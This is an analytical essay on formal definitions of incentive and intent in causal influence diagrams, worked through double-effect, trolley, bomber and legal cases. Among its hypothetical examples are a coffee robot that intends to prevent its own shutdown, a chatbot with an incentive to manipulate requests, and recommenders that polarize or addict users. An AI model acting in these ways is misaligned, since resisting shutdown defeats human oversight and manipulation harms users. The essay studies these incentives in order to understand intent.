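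When an agent makes several decisions, a variable can be an effect of one and a cause of the next. Carey defines incentives in this setting for one decision at a time, with the policy for the other decisions held fixed, so the same variable can have a response incentive for one decision and an instrumental control incentive for another. The request to the chatbot is an example. Suppose the bot is scored on the user's utility and obeys requests. Its second decision responds to the request. Its first decision, whether to manipulate, has an instrumental control incentive on the request, because replacing an honest request with a manipulated one would lower the average score from ½ to −½. The incentive therefore favours leaving the request alone.

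The combination is more worrying when an agent reads a person's present state in order to change a later one. Suppose a recommender has one session with a user on Monday and another on Tuesday. The user starts out unpolarized and is equally likely to be worried about crime or about prices, and the recommender can see which. A calm post always gets 6 clicks, while an outrage post gets 4 from an unpolarized user and 12 from a polarized one. On Monday the recommender can show an outrage post about either subject. If the subject matches the user's worry, the post has a 50% chance of polarizing him by Tuesday. If it doesn't match, the post does not change his opinion.

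On Tuesday, the best policy is to show an outrage post if he is polarized and a calm one if not. The total over both days then depends on Monday's post:

| Monday's post | Monday's clicks | Tuesday's average clicks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Outrage, matching his worry | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Outrage, not matching | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The optimal policy on Monday matches the post to his worry, so there is a response incentive on the worry. There is also an instrumental control incentive on his opinion on Tuesday, because the total would fall from 13 to 10 if the recommender showed the matching post but he held the opinion that a calm post would have produced. On Tuesday, the recommender responds to the opinion it tried to change the day before.

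If the recommender had no data on what the user was worried about, an outrage post would match his worry only half the time and earn 11.5 clicks on average, so the recommender would show the calm post instead. Removing that data would protect the user, but the instrumental control incentive would remain, because the recommender would still get more clicks if he were polarized.

Finding both incentives does not by itself show that the recommender responds to his worry in order to change his opinion. In this example we can check by supposing that his opinion on Tuesday were fixed in advance. Both outrage posts get 4 clicks on Monday whatever his worry is, and the calm post would then be the better choice that day, so the recommender would gain nothing by responding to his worry.

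## A garage fire that destroys a neighbour's car: defining intent by what the agent would do without the effect

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car. Ward and colleagues use this case to introduce their test for intent. An agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too.

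Suppose the insurance pays 10, the garage is worth 4 to Bob, and he doesn't care about Alice's car. He ends up with 10 if he burns the garage and 4 if he leaves it alone. If he would receive the payout even without burning the garage, he would have 14 by leaving it alone, so he would not start the fire. He therefore intended to collect the payout. If something else would destroy the car when he left the garage alone, he would still have only 4 by doing so, and he would still start the fire. He therefore did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew that he would.

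The test also covers means. The insurer pays because the garage has burned down, so losing the garage is a step towards the payout. If lightning were certain to destroy it anyway, Bob would receive 10 and lose the garage without lighting a match. That is just as good for him as arson, so he intended to destroy the garage, even though he would rather have kept it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which adopts this definition of intent in its account of deception, simplifies the test to whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed. The two versions can give different answers in a tie like this one, because Bob would be indifferent between the options and might light the match anyway.

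Ward and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a robot that fetches coffee. It has to acquire the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Suppose the robot gains 10 points for the coffee and loses 1 point for each step, so it ends with 7. If it were certain that nobody would switch it off, it could skip the third step and end with 8. The robot therefore intends to prevent its own shutdown as a means of getting the coffee.

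### Several reasons for one action

Ward and colleagues also describe a woman who donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. She would not donate for only one of these benefits. The charity also signs her up to its newsletter. Suppose the donation costs 6, each of the three benefits is worth 4 to her, and the newsletter is worth nothing. Donating is then worth 12 − 6 = 6.

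| What she would get without donating | Value of not donating | At least 6? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people | 4 | No |
| Helping people and the newsletter | 4 | No |
| Helping people and looking good | 8 | Yes |
| Helping people, looking good and the newsletter | 8 | Yes |

By the first version of the test, she does not intend any of the benefits, because she would still donate for the other two. The second version therefore considers sets of outcomes. An agent intends an outcome if it belongs to a set that would make an alternative just as good, and no smaller part of that set would be enough. Any two of the benefits, such as helping people and looking good, form such a set, so she intends all three. She does not intend to receive the newsletter, because any sufficient set that includes it would still be sufficient without it.

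The second version of the test makes a difference when the donor has more reason to donate than she needs. Ward and colleagues introduce it by noting that one reason alone may not be enough to make an agent act, but the first version can handle such a case. If the donation cost 10, it would be worth only 2, and she would need all three benefits to justify it. Guaranteeing any one of them would give her 4 without donating, so the first version would already count all three as intended.

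### Outcomes that happen by luck

A spy in an enemy navy wants to lead its submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or to the west. She knows where it is and signals that direction. Suppose the submarines receive her signal 80% of the time. Otherwise they choose a direction at random and enter the minefield half the time. She succeeds 90% of the time, 80% because of her signal and 10% by luck. If she always signalled the safe direction, she would succeed only 10% of the time.

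Suppose the submarines would enter the minefield whenever they received a signal, even if she had sent them the safe direction. Signalling the safe direction would then also succeed 90% of the time, making it just as good. It would not be as good if success were guaranteed in only some of the situations where the signal arrives, and also guaranteeing success where the submarines enter the minefield by chance would add nothing. The spy therefore intends the submarines to go east when the minefield is in the east and her signal arrives, but not when they go there by chance. To capture this, the third version of the test looks for a smallest sufficient set of situations as well as of outcomes.

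### The formal definition

Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $\mathrm{REF}(\pi)$ a set of reference policies, the alternatives we compare it with. A setting $\varepsilon$ gives a value to every exogenous variable, so a setting and a policy together determine everything that happens.

We choose a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ and, for each variable $Y$ in it, a set of settings $w^Y$. A contextual intervention gives $Y$ the value it would have had under $\pi$ in those settings, and leaves it to its usual function in all others. If $W$ stands for all the chosen sets of settings, the agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable $O$ in setting $\varepsilon$ when three conditions hold:

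- $\mathbf{Y}$ includes $O$, and $w^O$ includes $\varepsilon$.
- For some reference policy $\hat{\pi}$, $\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|W}}]$.
- No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies this inequality.

The left side of the inequality is what the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the chosen outcomes happened anyway. For Bob, the left side is 10. The right side is 14 if $\mathbf{Y}$ contains only the payout and 4 if $\mathbf{Y}$ contains only the car.

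Carey explicitly requires the alternative to be worse than the agent's policy to begin with. Otherwise the inequality holds before we guarantee anything, so the smallest sufficient set is empty and the agent intends nothing. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can keep a user watching with either his favourite genre or an addictive video, which are equally good for the recommender. If we compare the addictive video only with his favourite genre, the recommender intends nothing by showing it, but if we compare it with a genre he won't watch, the recommender intends to keep him watching.

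### Choosing the alternatives

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) introduced reference sets in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They found that comparing an action with every possible alternative could give strange results. In one example, a philanthropist can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and each programme has an overhead of 1. The first programme is therefore worth 8, the second 6, and doing nothing 0.

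He chooses the first programme. Compared with both alternatives, he intends to support the schools but not the clinics, although it seems natural to say that he intends to support both. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so the schools are a sufficient set by themselves. If the 4 clinics were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth only 5 and doing nothing would be worth 4.

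Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by comparing the first programme only with doing nothing. Guaranteeing the schools then gives him 5, the clinics 4, and both 9. Since he needs both to reach 8, he intends both. Their definition requires every smaller set to fail against all the reference actions. We can read Ward and colleagues' version as testing one alternative at a time. On that reading, he intends to support the clinics even if the second programme is also in the reference set.

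Doing nothing is not always the right comparison. Suppose a man can save George, or save Tom and Jim and ruin his new shoes. He values each person saved at 10, ruined shoes at −10.5, and the time and trouble of a rescue at −1, whether he saves one person or two. He saves George, which is worth 9, because saving the other two is worth 8.5. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George, since his shoes would have survived either way. Compared with saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to protect his shoes, because if they were certain to survive, saving Tom and Jim would be worth 19 and he would do that instead.

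Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set may need to include what society regards as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about which alternatives to include. A judgement about what the man ought to have done can therefore affect the verdict on what he intended.

### When a means hides an end

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also describe a problem with requiring the smallest sufficient set, using an example that Sander Beckers suggested. Studying for an exam lowers a student's utility by 1, but it gets her good grades, which add 10, and the grades get her a job, which adds another 10. Studying therefore has a net utility of 19.

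If the good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and not studying would be worth 20. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10. The grades are therefore sufficient by themselves, and the definition doesn't count the job as intended, although the job provides half of her gain.

The verdict changes if we add a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades and assign the value of 10 to that instead of to the grades. The accomplishment and the job are each worth 10 alone and 20 together, so both now belong to a smallest sufficient set. She therefore counts as intending to get the job, although only our description of her has changed. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same results because it also requires the smallest sufficient set.

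### The viewer who falls asleep

This way of testing intentions is older than the 2018 definition. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, removed outcomes from an influence diagram and checked whether the best policy changed. Their main example was a person who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Diverting it is still the best policy when the one person's death is removed from the diagram, so that death is foreseen but not intended.

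Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version has two parts. The first determines which variables an agent intends to affect. It uses essentially the inequality above, but guarantees the outcomes in every setting. This part doesn't identify which outcome the agent intends. A doctor who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient survives, but if the patient dies, the doctor did not intend the death. The second part therefore counts a value of the variable as intended only if it is the best for the agent among those the agent thinks its action might produce.

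Ward and colleagues find two faults in the second part. Under it, an agent can intend outcomes that it cannot influence, and it can fail to intend the outcomes that were its reason for acting. Both faults appear in their example of a viewer who sometimes falls asleep with the app on.

Suppose a recommender maximizes a user's watch time. On 90% of evenings he stays awake, and he watches for 2 hours if it shows him an addictive video and not at all if the video is dull. On the other 10% he falls asleep and the app plays for 8 hours, whatever the recommender shows. The addictive video averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 hours, and the dull one averages 0.8.

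By the 2018 definition, the recommender intends to affect the viewing time. With the addictive video, the viewing time can be 2 hours or 8 hours, and 8 is better. The definition therefore implies that the recommender intends the 8 hours, which it has no control over, but not the 2 hours, even though they are its reason for showing the addictive video.

Ward and colleagues' definition reverses both verdicts. If the 2 hours were guaranteed on the evenings when the user stays awake, the dull video would also average 2.6 hours. Guaranteeing the 8 hours on the other evenings would change nothing, because they would happen anyway.

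Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed a related difficulty with looking only for the best outcome. It seems strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000. They suggest "hopes" is a better word when success depends heavily on chance, and that a person may hope for any reasonably good outcome.

### Intentions depend on beliefs

The functions and probabilities in the definition describe the world as the agent believes it to be. This matters in the case of Louis, who accidentally ran over his uncle on the way to kill him. Suppose his uncle's death is worth 10 to Louis and running over a pedestrian is worth −5.

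In Louis's own model, the pedestrian is a stranger. Running him over is worth −5 and avoiding him is worth 0, so avoiding him is better, and Louis intends nothing by hitting him. In a model of the true situation, the pedestrian is Louis's uncle, and running him over is worth 10 − 5 = 5. If the uncle were certain to die anyway, avoiding him would be worth 10. Applying the test to this model would give the wrong result that Louis intended to kill his uncle by running him over.

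Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, adapt the 2018 definition to situations with several agents. But they use a model of the actual situation and assume that every agent knows it. They suggest that this may suit an arbiter or a system designer judging intentions from outside. It would not suit Louis's case, where the assumption is false.

### Intended outcomes and actual causes

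Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. Halpern's definition of an actual cause handles cases in which something else would otherwise have produced the same effect. For example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, but if she hadn't, Billy would have thrown his rock and broken it. Her throw is still an actual cause because Billy didn't throw, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle would have survived without her throw.

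The proof relies on choosing the smallest sufficient set. If an outcome would have been the same in some setting under the alternative policy, guaranteeing it in that setting changes nothing, so we can leave the setting out and the inequality still holds. A smallest sufficient set therefore contains only outcomes that the agent's choice affects, so an agent cannot intend an outcome it believes it cannot influence. This avoids the problem with the 2019 account of control, under which a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign.

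The theorem holds in only one direction, although Carey describes intending an outcome and being its actual cause as equivalent. Bob's fire is an actual cause of the destruction of Alice's car, which he doesn't intend. An agent's decision can even be an actual cause of an outcome the agent wants but doesn't intend. If Suzy knows that Billy will break the bottle if she doesn't, and cares only that it breaks, she gains nothing by throwing, so by this definition she doesn't intend to break it. If she doesn't know about Billy, she believes the bottle will survive unless she throws, so she does intend to break it.

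### What the diagram cannot show

An agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision through the outcome variable to its utility. Ward and colleagues prove that this criterion is sound and complete. It is the same as the criterion for an instrumental control incentive, so here too the diagram can rule out an intention but cannot show that one is present.

In the original version of Bob's case, there is no path through Alice's car because he doesn't care about it. If he did care, we would have to add an arrow from the car to his utility. The diagram would be the same whether he would be sorry or pleased to see the car destroyed.

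If Bob's guilt over destroying Alice's car counts as −3, burning the garage is worth 7 to him. If something else were certain to destroy the car, leaving the garage alone would be worth only 4 − 3 = 1. He would still burn it, so he does not intend to destroy the car. If he instead hates Alice and destroying her car is worth 8 to him, burning the garage is worth 18. Leaving it alone would be worth 14 if only the payout were guaranteed, 12 if only the car's destruction were, and 22 if both were. He would leave the garage alone only if both were guaranteed, so he intends both. The diagram alone does not show whether Bob was trying to destroy the car or regretted destroying it as a side effect of getting the payout.

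The instrumental control incentive does not separate the two cases either. If Bob burned the garage and the car survived, he would get 10, which differs from both 7 and 18, so the incentive is present whether he is sorry or pleased. The incentive exists if removing the effect from the optimal decision changes utility at all, whereas the test for intent is whether an alternative decision would become just as good if it also had the effect. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the 2015 concept of intention was more refined than theirs because it included only what determines optimal behaviour, although they thought it still lacked a proper formal definition.

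The test for intent can also miss an effect that is essential to the agent's decision. The table compares Bob's case with the two recommenders from earlier sections, one that shows a single post and one that has sessions with the user on Monday and Tuesday. For each effect, the last column covers the case where only that effect is guaranteed.

| Effect | Actual decision | Actual decision without the effect | Alternative with the effect | Control incentive? | Intended? |
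|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout (Bob indifferent to the car) | 10 | 0 | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| Destroyed car (Bob sorry about it) | 7 | 10 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Polarized user, single post | 7 | 4 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Polarized user, two days | 13 | 10 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The single-post recommender shows the outrage post only because it polarizes the user. But the definition does not count the polarization as intended, because the calm post gets 6 clicks whether or not the user is polarized. The recommender can benefit from the polarization only by showing the outrage post, which is also the post that causes it.

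Over two days, the recommender can benefit on Tuesday from a user who is already polarized, whatever it showed him on Monday. If he were going to become polarized anyway, the recommender would do better to show him the calm post on Monday, so the definition counts the polarization as intended. With a single post, the definition does not count the polarization as intended, but that does not mean it was incidental. Carey's thesis proposes a second definition of intent, which removes the effect from the actual decision and would count the polarization as intended.

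## Two bombers: how well the definitions match intending and foreseeing

Philosophers often distinguish intending from foreseeing with an example of two pilots whose bombs kill the same number of civilians. The tactical bomber tries to destroy a munitions factory, knowing that people working in the shops around it will die. The terror bomber kills civilians so that the enemy will lose heart and surrender. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of double effect hold that the tactical raid can be permissible and the terror raid is not, even if the deaths are equally certain. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* credits the now popular version of the example to Michael Bratman, who drew on earlier cases by Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett.

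We can apply the published definitions of incentive and intent to both pilots. Suppose destroying the factory is worth 10 to the tactical bomber, surrender is worth 10 to the terror bomber, and the deaths count as −3 for each. Each raid is then worth 7, and staying at base is worth 0. Both pilots regret the deaths, but *The Doctrine of Double Effect: Intention and Evaluation* points out that regret does not make the terror bomber's action permissible. The table adds a second tactical bomber, who doesn't care about the deaths.

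| | Tactical, regrets the deaths | Tactical, doesn't care | Terror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Raid in which nobody dies | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Staying at base, but the same people die | −3 | 0 | 7 |
| Instrumental control incentive on the deaths? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intends the deaths? | No | No | Yes |

To test for an instrumental control incentive, we keep the raid and remove the deaths. The first tactical bomber would gain 3 units of utility, and the terror bomber would lose 7 because the enemy would not surrender. Both have the incentive because their utility changes. Only the pilot who doesn't care about the deaths lacks it.

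To test for intent, we suppose that the pilot stays at base but the deaths happen anyway. The tactical bomber would get a utility of −3, so he would still prefer the raid and does not intend the deaths. The terror bomber would get his surrender without flying, for a utility of 10 − 3 = 7, the same as from the raid. The definition counts a tie as intent, so he intends the deaths. If flying lowered his utility at all, he would strictly prefer to stay at base.

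The test for intent therefore separates the pilots as the doctrine requires, but the incentive does not, just as it did not show whether Bob was sorry or pleased about Alice's car. We could separate the pilots by also recording whether utility rises or falls when the deaths are removed.

### An incentive to spare civilians

An incentive on a regretted effect can be good, because it can lead an agent to avoid that effect. Suppose the shops are empty at night, so a night raid would kill nobody but would have only an 80% chance of destroying the factory. The night raid is worth 8 to both tactical bombers. The day raid is worth 7 to the bomber who regrets the deaths, so he prefers the night raid, but it is worth 10 to the one who doesn't care, so he flies by day.

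Michael Walzer, whom the encyclopedia cites, argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce that harm. The first pilot does this by giving up a fifth of his chance of success, because the deaths affect his utility. That is also why he has an instrumental control incentive on them. He still has this incentive when he chooses the night raid, since the deaths in a day raid would lower that raid's value from 8 to 5.

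If we treated every such incentive as a warning sign, we would flag the more careful pilot but not the careless one. Designers create the same kind of incentive when they penalize an AI system for causing harm, and they would usually want the system to have it.

### The man in the cave mouth

The bombers are an easy case because everyone agrees on how to describe the effects. Foot (1967) gives a harder one in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. A large man leading a party of explorers out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth while floodwater rises behind him. The explorers have a stick of dynamite, and Foot imagines them arguing that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She thinks that supporters of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but find it hard to say why.

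Suppose escape is worth 10 to the explorers and the man's death counts as −3. His head is outside the cave, so he would survive if they did nothing. One way to draw the case is:

- dynamite → man blown apart
- man blown apart → exit clear → explorers escape
- man blown apart → man dead

If something else blew him apart, the exit would be clear and the explorers would have 7, the same as with the dynamite, so they intend to blow him apart. But if he simply died, his body would still block the exit, and they would drown and have −3. Under the formal definition, they therefore do not intend his death, just as the excuse claims.

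If we instead use a single variable for being blown apart and killed, the explorers intend both. The definition doesn't determine which diagram to use, which is a version of what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Foot asked what criterion could show that an effect is close enough to what people aim at to count as part of their aim.

Causal modelling offers a partial answer. Modellers usually require that each variable in a diagram can, at least in principle, be set independently of the others. Nobody can be blown apart and still be alive, so being blown apart and being dead should not be separate variables, which would rule out the explorers' excuse.

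It would not settle the medical case Foot discussed, in which a surgeon can save a woman in labour only by crushing the child's skull. H. L. A. Hart had observed that the child's death is not strictly a means of saving her. The crushed skull and the death are easier to separate than the two events in the cave, but Foot thought they were also much too close for the doctrine to treat differently. According to the encyclopedia, no clear resolution has emerged.

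Foot mentions another version of the cave story, in which the man's head is inside and he will drown with the others. He then dies whatever the others do, so by Ward and colleagues' definition they cannot intend his death unless the diagram distinguishes dying in an explosion from drowning.

### Civilians who only have to look dead

Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, raised the same problem for the terror bomber. The bomber doesn't strictly need the civilians to be dead, since it would serve him just as well if they only seemed dead until the war was over. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the general worry that what looks like an intended bad effect may turn out to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen bad one.

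Suppose we draw the case as a chain, bombs → civilians dead → civilians look dead → surrender. If the civilians merely looked dead without a raid, the bomber would have 10. If they died without a raid, they would also look dead, and he would have 7. Either effect alone would make staying at base as good as the raid, so he intends both.

Now suppose we draw a fork, in which the bombs cause injuries and the injuries separately cause the civilians to die and to look dead. If the bomber stayed at base and the civilians died anyway, but without looking dead, the enemy would fight on. The bomber's payoff would be −3, so by the definition he no longer intends the deaths.

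The fork is the worse of the two diagrams because it is wrong about the effect of an intervention. If an epidemic killed the same civilians, they would look dead, but the fork implies that they would not. Once we add the missing arrow from being dead to looking dead, the terror bomber intends the deaths.

The same check gives the opposite answer in the cave. If the stuck man died of a heart attack, his body would still block the exit, so the diagram correctly has no arrow from his death to the clear exit. Under the definition, then, Bennett's bomber intends to kill, while Foot's explorers intend only to blow a man apart, as long as we allow a separate variable for blowing him apart. Getting the causal facts right removes some of the arbitrariness, but it is hard to believe that the moral difference between the two cases depends on whether the man's body would still block the exit after he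 died.

### What the agent intends for the victims

According to the encyclopedia, Warren Quinn proposed a way around the problem of closeness by distinguishing direct from indirect agency. In direct agency, an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and this contributes to harming them. The harm itself need not be useful. Quinn's distinction need not align perfectly with the one between intended and foreseen harm, according to an earlier version of the encyclopedia's article.

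We can apply Quinn's idea with the same formal test by asking whether the agent intends anything that happens to the victims and leads to their deaths, rather than whether it intends the deaths themselves. The explorers intend to blow the man apart, so it no longer matters whether his death is a separate variable. Bennett's bomber intends the civilians to be struck down, and that is enough even if he needs them only to look dead. The tactical bomber intends nothing for the people in the shops, because nothing that happens to them helps him destroy the factory.

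This version covers more cases than the traditional doctrine, including some that its supporters want to permit. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades uses his own body as a shield. Shelly Kagan pointed out that if someone else shoved him onto it, we would certainly say that person intended the harm to him as a means of saving the others. By the same reasoning, the soldier who jumps intends the harm to himself. Quinn could accept this, because he held that direct agency needs a greater benefit to justify it than indirect agency does, not that it is always wrong.

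### Acting because of an effect

Another difficult case is a variation on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people on the main track. A bystander can turn it onto a side track that loops back towards the five from the other direction. A man is on the loop, and his body would stop the trolley. If he weren't there, the trolley would go round and kill the five anyway.

Frances Kamm argued that someone can turn the trolley without intending it to hit the man. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she distinguished acting in order to produce an effect from acting because the effect will occur. In her example, a woman wants to give a party for fun but would not do so if she had to clean up alone. She knows that her guests will feel indebted to her and help. She gives the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Kamm called this the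 doctrine of triple effect because it adds a third kind of effect to those that people intend and those that they merely foresee.

Suppose the fun counts as 10, clearing up alone as −12, and each death in the trolley case as −1. The table compares both cases with the single-post recommender, which shows an outrage post that polarizes the user.

| Effect | Actual decision | Actual decision without the effect | Alternative | Alternative with the effect |
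|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guests feel indebted | 10 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Man on the loop is hit | −1 | −5 | −5 | −6 |
| User is polarized | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

In all three rows, the alternative is still worse than the actual decision after the effect is added to it. For example, if something else hit and killed the man while the trolley stayed on the main track, all six people would die. Ward and colleagues' definition therefore agrees with Kamm that the bystander does not intend the man to be hit. But in all three rows, the agent would have no reason to act as it does if the effect did not follow.

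Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues reach a different verdict on the loop because their 2015 definition removes the effect and checks whether the best decision changes. They conclude that the bystander intends to hit the man, because without the collision the trolley would not stop and the best decision would change. They also conclude that the bystander doesn't intend to kill him, because the trolley would stop even if he survived. The second definition in Carey's thesis also removes the effect, and would count all three effects in the table as intended.

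The two approaches therefore disagree on just the cases that Kamm put in a separate category. The effects in these cases are reasons for acting, so they are not incidental, but the agent would not make an extra effort to bring them about for their own sake or for some other plan. Someone worried about a recommender polarizing people would probably want a definition that includes them.

The loop verdict also depends on how we describe the effect. If the variable is "the man's body stops the trolley" and we add that to leaving the switch alone, the five survive and only one person dies. That outcome is as good as the outcome of turning the trolley, so the bystander now counts as intending the effect. A natural reply to Kamm is that this description is better, because a collision that didn't stop the trolley would help no one. John Mikhail found that people judge turning the trolley less permissible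 with the loop than with an ordinary side track, although the same number die. This suggests that many see the man on the loop as a means, though it doesn't show which description they have in mind.

### Intentions as plans

Bratman treats an intention as part of a plan, not only as a reason for a present action. The agent tries to carry out the plan and uses it to rule out conflicting options. In one of his examples, each bomber could also order a troop movement that would alarm the enemy into evacuating the civilians. The terror bomber has to reject this option because it conflicts with his plan to kill them, but the tactical bomber can order it.

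Foot had noticed something similar. If the man on the side track clings to the tunnel wall as the trolley passes, the driver doesn't jump out and hit him with a crowbar. But a judge who plans to hang an innocent man to pacify a mob has to find another way to kill him if the hanging fails.

A utility calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose the troop movement is worth 2 to either pilot. It raises the value of the tactical raid from 7 to 10 + 2 = 12, but leaves the terror raid worth only 2, because nobody dies and the enemy doesn't surrender. A terror bomber who compares every combination of actions will therefore reject the troop movement, even without a settled plan. Bratman was more interested in people, who cannot reconsider everything at every moment and rely on earlier decisions to narrow their options.

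Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also wanted their definition to cover plans. They describe a trolley heading for one person, with a switch that would turn it towards five people on a side track, and a second switch that could then send it onto an empty track. Throwing the first switch looks terrible by itself, but their model works out the whole sequence and infers that the agent intends to throw the second switch and save everyone. Ward and colleagues similarly apply their test to a policy, which specifies later decisions as well as the first. Neither definition distinguishes an agent that has committed to a plan from one that recalculates at each step and happens to make the same choices.

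In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord instead write double effect as rules in a formal logic that can represent what an agent believes and intends. Ward and colleagues object that logics of this kind usually take intention as a primitive notion and are hard to combine with statistical learning. We can use these logics to check whether an intention satisfies the doctrine, but we still need a way to find out what a trained system intends.

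### How people judge intentions

A definition could also be tested against the judgements of people who have never read philosophy. Intentions clearly matter to them. In an example from Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), a person raises a hand and hits someone who has just stood up. We would blame the person more if the blow was deliberate than if they were eagerly trying to answer a question.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and told them about Hank, who turns a trolley from a main track onto a side track. There were 11 versions, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. Participants said whether it was morally permissible for Hank to throw the switch, whether he did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also judged whether he believed that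 all lives should be valued equally or only those of loved ones.

In every version, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill them. They were most likely to say that he acted to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he turned the trolley towards his brother.

The participants didn't know what Hank wanted, so the researchers' model had to infer it from his action. If he turns the trolley from one stranger towards two, he probably doesn't value every life equally, and he may want someone dead. But if the one person on the main track is his brother, he may just be trying to save him. The model assumed that Hank was unlikely to want to kill anyone, and that if he favoured loved ones, he would value his brother as much as 30 strangers. It predicted whether people would find the action permissible by giving a weight of 0.8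 to the inferred intention and 0.2 to the number of lives saved or lost.

The model's predictions correlated with the participants' answers at 0.97, or 0.95 in a simpler version with three adjustable parameters instead of five. This is a close fit, but to only 11 versions of one story, and the researchers do not report testing the same parameters on new stories. The experiment also used only the ordinary side track, so it provides no evidence about the loop. The results support the general idea that people infer intentions by asking what would make an action worth choosing, but do not show that people use this particular definition.

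Joshua Knobe's experiments are harder to reconcile with the formal definitions. In 2003 he asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company. In one version of the story, the chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits, and the programme goes ahead. Of those who read this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. In the other version, the programme would help the environment, and only 23% of readers said he helped it intentionally. The replication project Many Labs 2 repeated the comparison with almost 8,000 people in 2018 and found a bigger difference.

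Under Ward and colleagues' test, the chairman intends neither effect. If the profits are worth 10 and he is indifferent to the environment, dropping the programme is worth 0 whether or not the environment changes anyway. The result is the same for harm and help because the test does not depend on which is worse.

This isn't necessarily a fault, because Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from acting intentionally. Knobe found in later experiments that people were much less willing to say that harming the environment was the chairman's intention than that he harmed it intentionally. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoided the problem by asking what Hank did "in order to" achieve.

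Knobe's results may be more troubling for the doctrine of double effect itself. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who turns a trolley towards a track worker to save a rare wildflower. We may be tempted to say that this person intended the worker's death, but that someone who did the same to save five people did not. If disapproval leads us to call an effect intended, we cannot then use the intention to justify our disapproval. A formal test avoids this circular reasoning only if the people applying it choose the variables and the alternatives without first deciding whom to blame.

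### Side effects that the law counts as intended

Criminal law also distinguishes what people aim at from what they foresee, but it doesn't always excuse them for what they only foresee. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, uses an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes.

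Lawyers say he has direct intent to destroy the plane and oblique intent to kill the passengers. In England and Wales, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain and the defendant knew this. Oblique intent can therefore be enough for murder. The American Model Penal Code similarly distinguishes acting purposely from acting knowingly.

In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton applies the 2015 and 2018 definitions of intent to the plane bomber, who could have gone shopping instead. Under both definitions, he intends to collect the money but does not intend the deaths. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result, as it did for Bob and Alice's car, and they state that they are defining only direct intent.

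Ashton therefore adds a definition of oblique intent, which requires that the agent directly intend something else. A side effect is then obliquely intended if its probability is above a chosen threshold, either given the action or given that the action achieves its purpose. The second test matters if the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but they will certainly die if the bomber achieves his purpose. Without this test, people could escape blame for a harmful plan by choosing one that was unlikely to work.

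By this definition, the tactical bomber obliquely intends the civilian deaths. The terror bomber intends them directly, so the law's broader idea of intention covers both pilots. This seems right in Foot's example, where merchants sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous and gravediggers distribute the same oil to create business for themselves. Only the gravediggers need anyone to die, but Foot says that all of them would count as murderers in both law and morality. When a foreseen harm seems justified, as with a surgeon's incision, Ashton notes that the excuse has to come from elsewhere, such as the doctrine of double effect or the defence of necessity.

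Ashton lists 12 requirements for a legal definition of intent in algorithms. They include that an agent can intend only what it foresees, that its own beliefs determine what is foreseeable, that it intends the necessary means to its ends, and that intent doesn't depend on success. Ward and colleagues discuss seven of the requirements and say their definition meets all but the one about side effects.

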